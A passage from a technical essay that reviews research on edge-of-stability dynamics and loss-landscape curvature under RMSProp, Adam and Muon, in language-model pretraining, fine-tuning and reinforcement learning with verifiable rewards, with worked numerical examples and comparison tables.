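The central flow, introduced above for gradient descent, describes the path of such a centre. Cohen and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp, and it accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several kinds of network. They conclude from it that RMSProp's oscillation adjusts the steps to the local curvature and also steers the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where longer steps are possible. They call the second effect "acceleration via regularization".

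A simplified version of RMSProp, with one ν shared by all the weights, shows roughly how this works. At the edge of stability, the sharpness S satisfies S/√ν = 2/η, so the effective step size η/√ν equals 2/S. This is the largest stable step size for the current sharpness, whatever the learning rate η.

The learning rate now sets the width of the oscillation. If the slope of the valley floor is small and ν keeps up with the gradients, √ν is about S times the typical distance from the floor. The edge condition then puts this distance at η/2, whatever the curvature. An oscillation with variance σ² adds ½σ²∇S to the average gradient, which in this case comes to

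(η²/8)∇S

A higher learning rate therefore lengthens the effective step only by moving the weights to flatter regions, not at a given point. It makes the weights oscillate more widely, which pushes them harder towards those regions.

This is compatible with the finding that raw sharpness keeps rising under Adam, because the push toward lower sharpness may be too weak to stop the rise. In plain gradient descent, the oscillation grows until its push exactly cancels progressive sharpening. In the simplified RMSProp, the learning rate fixes the size of the push, so sharpness can keep rising, though it stays lower than it would without the push. For example, in the earlier two-weight loss with g = 2, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a push of at most 0.00125 against a slope of 2. The push also shrinks with the square of the learning rate, which agrees with the sharper solutions that Adam reaches at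 small learning rates.

The same calculation limits how far the average path can climb. With this push, the path descends L + (η²/8)S instead of the loss L alone. The loss along the average path can therefore rise, which it never does under the central flow of gradient descent, but by at most η²/8 times the fall in sharpness. At η = 0.001, a fall of 10,000 in sharpness would allow the loss to rise by about 0.001. So the oscillation could take the average path over only a low barrier on the way to a flatter region.

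Adam's momentum makes the average path harder to model because the velocity oscillates together with the weights. In *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, Regis and Chewi (2026) extended their rod flow to Adam by making it follow the running average of gradients, m, together with the weights. The average of squared gradients, ν, doesn't need this treatment because squaring removes the changes of sign, so ν varies smoothly.

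They tested the rod flow on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, all trained with full batches on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They compared it with the smooth path that Adam would follow with infinitely small steps. The rod flow stayed several orders of magnitude closer to the midpoint of the real run than that path did, and its preconditioned sharpness settled at the correct threshold. Rod flows for seven related optimizers, including heavy-ball momentum and RMSProp, did about as well.

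The three Adam runs used β₁ = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, all below the usual 0.9, and Regis and Chewi report that the rod flow becomes less accurate as momentum increases. They suggest that the weights may repeat a cycle of four steps instead of two, which a single midpoint cannot describe. Fong and Yang proved that Adam has exact four-step cycles on a parabola, but only when β₂ is at most β₁², which rules out the default settings. It is therefore unclear whether such cycles explain the errors in real networks. The rod flow also leaves out minibatch noise, and it starts from runs that have already settled at the edge of stability, so it does not describe how they got there.

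## Curvature measured in language-model pretraining

The networks that showed the edge of stability under Adam were mostly small, and most of the exact tests used full batches. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, uses fresh minibatches and a learning rate that changes throughout the run. Researchers have only recently measured curvature under these conditions, because the usual method requires too much computation for large models.

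### Measuring curvature with a few extra evaluations

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Researchers usually find its largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, which requires differentiating the gradient. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, point out that this can take hundreds of multiplications and may still not converge. The fast attention code used in language models often doesn't support second derivatives. Most earlier studies therefore stopped at about 10 million weights.

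Their alternative, critical sharpness, can be measured using only the loss. The researchers take the update direction the optimizer has already computed and try steps of different lengths along it, doubling or halving the learning rate until they have one value that lowers the loss and one that raises it. Then they narrow the gap by bisection. The smallest learning rate that raises the loss is the critical learning rate, and critical sharpness is 2 divided by it. Each search starts from the previous estimate, so it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss.

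On a quadratic loss with plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is an average of the curvatures in all directions, weighted by the square of the gradient's component in each. It can therefore be far below the sharpness. Take the earlier loss ½(1000x² + y²), this time at x = 0.0001 and y = 0.5. The gradient is 0.1 across the valley and 0.5 along it, so critical sharpness is

(0.1² × 1000 + 0.5² × 1)/(0.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 39

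The sharpness is 1000, so any learning rate above 0.002 is unstable. The critical learning rate, above which the next step would raise the loss, is about 0.05, so a step at 0.01 still lowers the loss from 0.125 to 0.123. That step also makes x nine times larger, and the following step raises the loss to 0.153. A run with low critical sharpness may therefore already be unstable, even though its next step will lower the loss.

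Kalra and colleagues compared sharpness and critical sharpness on a small image classifier. With full batches, sharpness rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed almost level at first and then jumped to 2/η. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start.

### Small language models under AdamW

The language models had about 100 million weights and were trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, in batches of about a million tokens. The optimizer was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The learning rate followed the warmup-stable-decay schedule, and its peak took one of three values.

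At this size they could still compute the preconditioned sharpness, and it followed the schedule closely. It fell during warmup as the rising learning rate lowered the threshold, stayed at the threshold while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed. With weight decay of strength γ, the threshold is

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

At a learning rate of η = 0.001, weight decay of γ = 0.1 lowers 2/η only from 2,000 to 1,999.9, so the stability threshold is practically the same as Adam's, which is 38/η at β₁ = 0.9.

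Critical sharpness followed a similar course but stayed below that threshold during the constant phase. By definition, a step raises the loss once critical sharpness exceeds 2/η. The threshold is 19 times that value, so staying below it doesn't show that a typical step lowered the loss.

On a parabola, the gap can be a factor of 19. If Adam's scaling stays fixed and a weight swings between x and −x at the stability threshold, each step leaves the loss unchanged. The learning rate is then the critical one, so critical sharpness is 2/η, even though the preconditioned sharpness is 38/η. Kalra and colleagues attribute the gap in their runs to directions of lower curvature, but momentum would produce a gap even without them. We therefore can't tell from the comparison with the threshold how often a step in these runs raised the loss.

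### Progressive sharpening in a model with 7 billion weights

Kalra and colleagues also used a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The developers trained it on 4 trillion tokens of web text and then, in a stage they call mid-training, on 50 billion tokens of a more selective mixture.

Critical sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining and through mid-training. This extends the evidence for progressive sharpening to a model about 70 times larger than those in the previous experiment, trained on a realistic amount of data.

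These measurements don't show that OLMo-2 trained at the edge of stability. The threshold depends on batch size, and the researchers could use only about 65,000 tokens per batch, while the original batches held about 4 million. They also lacked the running averages that Adam had built up during training, so they rebuilt these over 100 steps with the weights held fixed, then averaged the critical learning rate over the next 100.

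The learning rate also fell throughout this period. If it followed the published cosine curve, which the developers cut off at four fifths of its planned length, it ended pretraining at about 19% of its peak, and the threshold rose about fivefold. Sharpness would increase as the threshold rose in a run at the edge, but it would also increase in a run that stayed below the edge.

### The edge of convexity

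A more direct test for the edge of stability is to check whether the learning rate is close to the largest one at which training would be stable on a local approximation of the loss. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights.

They first had to deal with a different instability. At every checkpoint after warmup, the Hessian had some negative eigenvalues, so the loss curved downwards in some directions. Under a quadratic approximation, the weights' displacement from the maximum along such a direction grows exponentially at any learning rate. With a curvature of −1 and η = 0.01, each step multiplies the displacement by 1.01, or about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. Halving the learning rate only roughly doubles the number of steps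 needed for the same growth. The real runs were stable, so the quadratic approximation must fail somewhere along these directions.

Cai and colleagues call this condition the edge of convexity when the negative curvature is small relative to the positive. In their runs, the negative curvature was less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature in magnitude. The Hessian of a single batch tends to look more negative than the average Hessian, so they developed a method that estimates the negative curvature from many batches.

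At a checkpoint with negative curvature in some direction, the loss falls on at least one side along that direction, so the checkpoint is not a local minimum. Even very small steps can move downhill that way.

### Is the edge of stability always there?

To test for the edge of stability, Cai and colleagues took the quadratic approximation of the loss and added a penalty just strong enough to cancel its negative curvature. They then simulated training on this adjusted loss from each checkpoint at a range of learning rates. The model is at the edge if the weights stay near the checkpoint at the learning rate used in training but diverge at a slightly higher one. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

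They found this pattern in many runs but not all. It depended on three settings:

- **Batch size:** With batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, training was at the edge for more of the run than with batches of 256. With small enough batches, the simulations after the early phase were stable at every rate tested.
- **Learning rate decay:** After a moderate cut in the rate, training left the edge and sometimes returned to it as the curvature rose. After a large cut, it did not return before the run ended.
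- **Peak learning rate:** At very high peaks, training went far beyond the edge. At one peak value, the simulation could tolerate only about a tenth of the rate in use. The model still trained, but its final loss was worse.

The batch size at which the edge appeared varied with the dataset, and tended to be higher for datasets on which training could use large batches without losing quality. In an earlier workshop abstract, Cai and colleagues report that the edge of convexity was present, and the edge of stability partially present, in models of up to 1.7 billion weights.

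Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, concluded instead that most language-model training is at an edge of stability whatever the batch size. They trained a model of 150 million weights with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. From checkpoints at 10%, 50% and 100% of training, they simulated further training while varying the learning rate and the batch size by factors of up to four. With large batches, curvature caused the instability, as in full-batch training. With small and medium batches, noise caused it, and reducing the batch size further could make the simulation diverge.

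Meterez and colleagues argue that Cai and colleagues could not separate the two kinds of instability because they varied only the learning rate. That may not explain the whole disagreement, since raising the learning rate should also trigger instability caused by noise. Other differences between the studies could matter too. Meterez and colleagues ran each simulation for up to 10% of training, with ten random orderings of the data, so rare instabilities had more chances to appear. They also removed negative curvature differently, by using an approximation whose curvature is never negative.

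Stability is ambiguous when training is noisy. Meterez and colleagues give an example with two equally likely training examples, of curvature 1 and 3, and a learning rate of 1. Each step multiplies the error by either 0 or −2. After ten steps, the error is exactly zero in all but about one run in a thousand, but the average squared error has grown 1,024-fold because of the rare runs that never drew the example with curvature 1. Cai and colleagues define their critical learning rate by the average squared distance, but a small number of simulations mostly shows typical behavior.

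Meterez and colleagues also found much more negative curvature than Cai and colleagues did. After Adam's rescaling, the negative eigenvalues were about as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and considerably larger at 1,024. They came almost entirely from one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is neurons that are almost never active, because Adam's rescaling magnifies curvature where gradients are nearly always zero. It is unclear why the two groups' results differ.

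### How far a simple approximation can replace training

Meterez and colleagues also tested how long training could continue on an approximation before the results differed from those of the real run. In one version, they replaced the network at a checkpoint with its linear approximation and kept the usual cross-entropy loss. This makes training a convex problem, with a single valley and no barriers.

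The approximation failed almost immediately when started from the checkpoint at 10% of training. From the halfway checkpoint, it predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for between 1% and 2.3% of the full run, depending on batch size. From the 90% checkpoint, it stayed that accurate for the rest of training at all three batch sizes.

The improvement in the last part of these runs didn't depend on crossing barriers, since training on a landscape without barriers gave nearly the same improvement. The evidence is indirect, because two runs can reach similar losses with different weights. It is also weak evidence about the first half of training, when the approximation fails quickly and a model learns much of its internal structure.

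### Muon

Developers increasingly use Muon as an alternative to AdamW for training language models. The gradient for each weight matrix is also a matrix, which can be split into directions whose strengths are called singular values. Muon keeps the directions but sets every singular value to 1, which makes the update orthogonal, or as nearly orthogonal as the matrix's shape allows.

If the gradient has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first direction, while Muon moves equally far in both. Like Adam, Muon can therefore take a full-sized step where the slope is faint, but it also magnifies faint noise. In practice, developers combine Muon with momentum and approximate the orthogonal matrix with a few matrix multiplications. They usually train some weights, such as those that represent individual tokens, with AdamW instead.

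The usual stability threshold doesn't carry over to Muon, as an example with a single weight shows. Without momentum, Muon moves the weight by exactly η towards lower loss, however steep the slope. On a parabola of any curvature, the weight approaches the minimum and then alternates between two points η apart, such as 0.3η and −0.7η from the minimum. The swings can't grow exponentially, because no step is longer than η.

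Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, introduced a generalized sharpness that accounts for the optimizer's own measure of distance. For Muon, it is the largest curvature over all updates whose singular values are at most 1. This is then normalized by dividing by the sum of the gradient's singular values, because the length of a Muon step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. In small networks trained with full batches and no momentum, the normalized sharpness settled near 2/η.

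In the one-weight example, the normalized sharpness is 1 divided by the distance from the minimum, so it alternates between about 3.3/η and 1.4/η whatever the parabola's curvature. At least in this simple case, a value near 2/η reflects the width of the oscillation and, unlike under gradient descent, does not limit the curvature.

### What comes apart under Muon

For gradient descent on a parabola, there is a single threshold at which a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses that step, and the oscillation neither grows nor shrinks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* that under Muon these three signs do not all appear at the same threshold.

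An example adapted from their proof has three directions, each with curvature 1, so a step moves the weights by η in each.

| Distances from the minimum before the step | After the step | Fall in loss | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8η, 0.8η, 0.8η | −0.2η, −0.2η, −0.2η | 0.9η² | reverses in all three directions |
| 0.1η, 1.1η, 1.2η | −0.9η, 0.1η, 0.2η | 0.9η² | reverses in one direction only |

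Both rows have the same curvature along the step and the same fall in loss, but the second run mostly keeps going in the same direction. The change in loss therefore doesn't determine whether the weights turn back.

Chen and colleagues tested this in language models of 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion weights, mostly without momentum. They defined an effective curvature along the actual update, for which the expected change in loss is

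½η²G(s − 2ρ/η)

G is the sum of the gradient's singular values, and s is the effective curvature. ρ is the fraction of the possible descent that remains after minibatch noise, so it is 1 with full batches and exact updates. The loss is expected to rise after a step if s exceeds 2ρ/η, where η is the learning rate.

In the 130-million-weight model, s stayed close to this boundary at all four learning rates, typically 4% to 6% below it. An average step therefore changed the loss very little, although the loss fell over the whole run. The normalized sharpness was much higher and approached 2/η. In the 1-billion-weight models, s also stayed near its boundary.

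Successive updates were nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them was typically between −0.03 and −0.05, where −1 would mean exact reversal. Noise alone could produce such small values, so Chen and colleagues tested that explanation in a tiny transformer. When they held the weights fixed and computed updates from different batches, the average cosine was slightly positive. Between successive training steps it was negative more than 99% of the time, which showed that the slight tendency to turn back was real. With momentum of 0.95, successive updates in the 130-million-weight model pointed in similar directions, with a typical cosine of 0.71, but the effective curvature still stayed around the boundary.

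*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a conclusion that seems incompatible with the others. The paper treats Muon as rescaling the gradient by a matrix, as Adam rescales it by a separate number for each weight, and computes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after this rescaling. In a small image classifier, this eigenvalue rose well above the usual threshold for momentum, yet training did not diverge.

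| Study | Training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamov and colleagues | small networks, full batches, no momentum | normalized generalized sharpness | settles near 2/η |
| Chen and colleagues | language models, minibatches, mostly no momentum | the same, plus effective curvature and the angle between updates | sharpness approaches 2/η; the other signs come apart |
| Čović and colleagues | small image classifier, full batches, momentum 0.9 | largest eigenvalue after rescaling | above 3.8/η without divergence |

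Much of this disagreement probably comes from the use of different measures. In the second row of the three-direction example, the normalized sharpness is 3 divided by 2.4η, or 1.25/η. The largest eigenvalue after rescaling is 1 divided by the smallest distance, or 10/η. The first value is below the threshold of 2/η and the second is five times the threshold, yet the loss falls. Without momentum, the eigenvalue is provably never smaller than the normalized sharpness, so a run whose normalized sharpness has settled at 2/η may have an eigenvalue far above that.

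Čović and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that Muon's updates may be poorly aligned with the direction of the largest eigenvalue. Their experiment shows that the threshold for Adam is a poor guide to Muon, but Muon may still have some edge of stability. Because their runs use momentum, their results can't be compared exactly with those of the other two studies.

### A higher learning rate that hurts first and helps later

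Chen and colleagues also changed the learning rate in the middle of training. They took a checkpoint of the 130-million-weight model at step 7,000, where the rate for Muon was 0.04, and continued from it at 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. For each rate, they estimated how a single Muon update would change the loss on a fixed set of text:

| Learning rate from step 7,000 | Expected change in loss at the first step |
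|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.019 |
| 0.04 | −0.002 |
| 0.08 | +0.133 |

A learning rate of 0.02 was the best choice for the next step, and 0.08 was by far the worst. But after 1,000 steps at the doubled rate, the run had returned to the boundary where an average step leaves the loss about the same. All three runs kept their rates constant for 3,000 steps in total, then decayed them over 2,000 more. The run with the doubled rate ended with the lowest loss on text outside the training set. The model with 22 million weights gave the same result.

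A rule that accepted only improving steps would have rejected the change that led to the better model, so training at a practical step size clearly does not always follow the tweak-and-test version of local search. But this doesn't show that the run crossed a barrier. All three runs had the same number of steps, so the one with the largest learning rate could have travelled furthest along the same valley floor, as the river-valley account predicts. Chen and colleagues did not measure the loss between the final models, and the results for the smaller model come from single runs.

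### Loss spikes

The spikes in small SGD runs were mostly catapults, which happen when the curvature is too high for the learning rate. Catapults can also happen in language-model training, but Adam adds another possible cause of spikes, which Meterez and colleagues saw in their simulations.

If a token is missing from many batches in a row, the weights that represent it get no gradient, and Adam's running average ν shrinks. At β₂ = 0.95, √ν falls to about 0.6% of its previous value after 200 steps. When the token reappears, Adam divides the new gradient by the shrunken √ν and takes a very large step. The same can happen to neurons that are rarely active.

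Meterez and colleagues froze ν in their simulations, which made the problem worse. Nearly every simulation diverged after a single spike until they removed the 1% of text sequences most likely to cause one. Ordinary Adam is partly protected because it updates ν with the new gradient before dividing by √ν. Without momentum, no weight can then move by more than η/√(1 − β₂) in one step. This limit is about 4.5η at β₂ = 0.95 and 32η at β₂ = 0.999, so lowering β₂ reduces the largest possible jump. The AdamW runs by Cai and colleagues and the small models of Kalra and colleagues both used β₂ = 0.95.

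A spike of this kind begins with the weights for one token or neuron. The rest of the network may still be in the same valley, so the number of spikes is a poor measure of the number of barrier crossings.

Developers can reduce both kinds of spike with warmup, lower learning rates and gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a set limit. Under Adam, clipping keeps one extreme gradient from dominating the running averages. Under Muon without momentum, clipping doesn't change the size of the update, because Muon discards the gradient's overall scale. When Muon uses momentum, clipping still limits how much one batch contributes to the average.

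None of these studies tracked the curvature through a loss spike in a run as large as OLMo-2's. It remains uncertain how many of the spikes in such runs come from curvature and how many from rare tokens or other causes.

### Published training settings

The research runs imitate the training of large models, but they are much shorter and often use smaller batches.

| Model | Optimizer | Training tokens | Tokens per step | Learning rate |
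|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | AdamW | 4 trillion, then 50 billion | about 4 million | warmup of 2,000 steps, cosine decay, then linear decay to zero |
| Kalra and colleagues, 100 million weights | AdamW | up to 10 billion | about 1 million | warmup, constant, decay |
| Meterez and colleagues, 150 million weights | Adam | 3 billion | 1,000 to 1 million | warmup for 10% of training, then cosine decay or constant |
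| Chen and colleagues, 130 million weights | Muon, with AdamW for some weights | 5.2 billion | 131,000 | warmup for 5%, constant, decay over the last 20% |

OLMo-2's pretraining took about a million steps, so its warmup lasted only about 0.2% of the run. Its batches were about four times as large as the batches of 1,024 sequences with which Cai and colleagues often saw the edge of stability. Both facts make it plausible that OLMo-2 was at the edge for much of its training. But its learning rate fell almost continuously, and after a large enough fall, the smaller models left the edge and did not return.

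Outsiders can't make this comparison for the leading closed models. Their developers publish evaluations of the models' capabilities and risks, but they do not normally disclose the optimizer, learning rate schedule, batch size, clipping rule or record of loss spikes. They also do not release the intermediate checkpoints from which others could measure curvature. The claim that these models trained at an edge of stability is therefore an extrapolation from smaller and more open models.

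## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining

Carlsmith's argument concerns a model that already understands its situation when reward starts to change it, so it applies best after pretraining, when developers fine-tune the model on narrower data or train it by reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence on large steps comes from networks that began with random weights, and the language-model measurements come mainly from pretraining. The usual step size and the loss are both different after pretraining.

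### When a fine-tuning step raises the pretraining loss

Kalra and colleagues extended critical sharpness to measure how large a fine-tuning step can be before it damages what the model learned in pretraining. Let L₁ be the pretraining loss and L₂ the fine-tuning loss. The optimizer computes an update d from L₂ and moves the weights by −ηd. The relative critical learning rate is the smallest η at which this step raises L₁, and relative critical sharpness is 2 divided by that rate.

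Write g₁ and H₁ for the gradient and Hessian of L₁. If the step also lowers L₁ at first, relative critical sharpness on a quadratic approximation is

dᵀH₁d / (d·g₁)

The numerator is the curvature of the pretraining loss along the fine-tuning update. The denominator measures how well that update agrees with the one that pretraining would make. If the agreement falls tenfold and the curvature stays the same, the measure rises tenfold. If the two updates point in opposing directions, even the shortest step raises L₁ and the measure is infinite. A high value can therefore result from high curvature or from two tasks having little in common.

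Kalra and colleagues computed updates to OLMo-2 7B at the end of pretraining, using mixtures of mathematical text and the web text used in pretraining. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times as high for the web text as for other tasks. Adding web text lowered the web text's sharpness, but when the mixture was almost all web text, the values for mathematics and general knowledge rose. The sharpness curves crossed at about 70% web text, the mixture that allowed the longest step without worsening performance on any of the tasks.

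The model was then trained on a billion tokens, in 16,000 steps of about 65,000 tokens, with various shares of web text and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally rose most with little web text and a high learning rate. The same settings lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The best compromise was about 60% web text at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, close to the mixture suggested by the sharpness curves.

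Kalra and colleagues describe this as a choice between leaving the "pre-trained basin", which helps with mathematics, and staying in it, which preserves general knowledge. They count a run as leaving the basin if its learning rate is above the relative critical rate measured at the starting checkpoint. Exceeding that rate means only that the first step would raise the loss, which can happen without leaving the basin. The runs with higher learning rates also travelled further in the same number of steps, which could explain much of the difference in scores.

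Fine-tuning would not need large steps to cross a barrier in the pretraining loss L₁. It descends the fine-tuning loss L₂, so gradient flow can cross the barrier along a path where L₂ falls steadily. Changing the objective can therefore open paths that were closed during pretraining, and Carlsmith's requirement of steady improvement then applies only to the new objective.

### What reward adds to the slope

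In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers to problems and a program checks them. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem. It gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the incorrect answers less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, the problem contributes nothing to the update.

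Suppose a model has one weight z and produces the desired behaviour with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Supervised training on examples of the behaviour lowers −log p, while reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the behaviour lowers −p.

| p | Supervised: slope | Supervised: curvature | Reward: slope | Reward: curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
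| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Both losses fall as z rises, so their slopes are negative, and the table gives absolute values. The slope of the reward is very small when the behaviour is rare. GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises it from 0.01 to 0.1 in the first row. But a behaviour that never appears in the samples still gets no reward, so the slope that Carlsmith's argument requires is missing.

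However, a behaviour that the model produces once in a hundred attempts can be very different from what it usually does. A series of tiny changes to z, each raising the expected reward, leads from p = 0.01 to p = 0.99. The model's typical behaviour ends up completely different, even though the search is local in the weights.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) derives the Hessian for a simplified form of GRPO. Each answer contributes to it in proportion to the answer's advantage, so good and bad answers contribute with opposite signs. In the one-weight model, the curvature is negative until p reaches one half. A step can't overshoot a valley floor where the loss curves downwards, so the edge of stability could arise in this model only after the behaviour has become common.

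### Learning rates, clipping and collapse

Published research runs use very small learning rates. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights for 400 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁶. Training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give 10⁻⁶ as a typical rate. At 10⁻⁵, their training was less stable and accuracy on competition mathematics problems fell by roughly 30%.

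Peak learning rates for pretraining with Adam are commonly between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Adam ordinarily moves a weight by at most about the learning rate η per step, so 400 steps at η = 3 × 10⁻⁶ move it by at most about 0.0012. Pretraining at η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ can move it that far in four steps.

Adam's stability threshold, 38/η, is a hundred times higher at the smaller learning rate. But the preconditioned sharpness may be higher too, because Adam divides by √ν. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, found that √ν was concentrated at much lower values in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, with a spread about 22 times smaller. If the curvature does not shrink as much as the gradients, part of the extra margin disappears. A small learning rate alone therefore doesn't prove that a run is far from the edge of stability.

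Batch sizes are harder to compare between pretraining and reinforcement learning. OLMo-2's pretraining batches held about 4 million tokens, and nearly every token had its own target. In reinforcement learning a whole answer may get a single reward, so the gradient contains much less information per token. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a run that trained a small set of weights added to a model with 8 billion weights, using a batch size of 64 and a constant learning rate. The model learned until about step 200 but had lost nearly all its reward by step 280. A schedule with warmup and cosine decay avoided the collapse.

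GRPO also has its own form of clipping, based on the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote the answer. With an upper limit of 0.28, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1.28. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training was unstable at this setting, a common default. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines separate upper and lower limits with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and periodically resets that reference so that training can continue longer.

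Clipping the ratio does not limit the length of a step. On the first update after sampling, the ratio is 1 for every token, so no token is clipped. A long enough step can carry the ratio far past the limit, and clipping then only stops further movement in that direction from improving the objective.

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) suggests that something other than excessive curvature makes these runs collapse, at least when the answers come from an outdated copy of the model. In one set of runs, a model with 8 billion weights collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, respectively. The number of updates multiplied by the learning rate is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ in all three cases.

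An instability caused by overshooting should disappear below some learning rate. These runs instead failed after the same amount of gradient-flow time, which suggests that smaller steps followed much the same path to the same failure. This pattern did not hold at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, where it implied a collapse at update 640 but the run was still healthy at about update 800.

### How far the weights move, and in which directions

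Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had changed by no more than 10⁻⁵. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. When the researchers repeated two reinforcement learning runs and trained only the weights that had changed, they got nearly the same models. They suggested that reinforcement learning changes so few weights because the model trains on text close to what it already writes.

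In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disputed both the measurement and the explanation. Language models usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which spaces larger numbers further apart, so a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ can miscount changes. Using a tolerance relative to each weight's size, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished.

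Miahi and Belilovsky's measurements support this explanation. About 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. A change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight to alter its stored value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, or 26 steps of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the same direction. The optimizer keeps a more precise copy in which such steps accumulate, so the changes appear later. Consistent with this, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights falls as training goes on. Sparse updates therefore mainly reflect short steps and don't show that most weights are irrelevant to the reward.

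The direction of movement matters more for the edge of stability, because a run that avoids steep directions is less likely to bounce. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning avoids them. Measuring curvature would have required too much computation, so they used "principal weights" as a stand-in. To find these, they approximated each weight matrix by its few strongest components and picked the largest entries of the approximation. Earlier work had found that disturbing such weights badly damages a model's reasoning.

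The weights that visibly changed overlapped with the principal weights less than expected by chance. However, principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides small changes to large weights. The overlap fell further when Zhu and colleagues excluded low-magnitude principal weights, but rounding would also produce that drop.

Two other results are harder to attribute to rounding. The strongest components of each matrix hardly rotated or changed in size during reinforcement learning, but changed much more during supervised fine-tuning. Training only the non-principal or small weights, about 70% of the total, closely tracked ordinary training, while training only the principal half worked worst. A fine-tuning method that targets the principal components also tended to collapse early at higher learning rates. One would expect this if those directions were steep, but it is only indirect evidence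 about curvature.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a limit on how much each update changes the model's outputs. If a step can change the output distribution by only a fixed amount, it can be ten times longer in a direction where the outputs are a hundred times less sensitive, as measured by curvature. Their derivation assumes small steps, so it cannot show that real steps are small.

### Straight paths made of noisy steps

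Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the path of each weight across saved checkpoints. The line had an R² above 0.7 for over 70% of the weights, and the typical R² was near 0.8. The typical R² for supervised fine-tuning of the same model was about 0.4. A weight that took random steps would also give about 0.4 on average, so 0.8 suggests a real drift, but 0.7 is not a demanding threshold. The pattern held in 13 settings, including models with up to 32 billion weights.

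*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) finds a much closer fit, with R² above 0.98 for most matrices, when it tracks only the strongest component of each matrix's change. It also cites work disputing that this component must move in a straight line.

The drift is regular enough that Wang and colleagues could predict later weights by extending the lines. By returning to ordinary training at intervals, they matched the performance of standard training 6.1 times faster. The straightness persisted at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and under plain SGD, so they ruled out small steps and Adam as its main causes. Their explanation is that rewards are so noisy that only the most frequent patterns survive averaging, and these keep pointing in the same direction.

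Checkpoints many steps apart can't show whether the weights bounce in between, because the average path is smooth even at the edge of stability. In their work on Adam, Mukherjee and colleagues compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. The cosine would be near 1 if the weights descended smoothly without noise, and clearly negative if they swung regularly between the walls of a valley in the loss. The near-zero value in reinforcement learning fits steps that consist mostly of noise.

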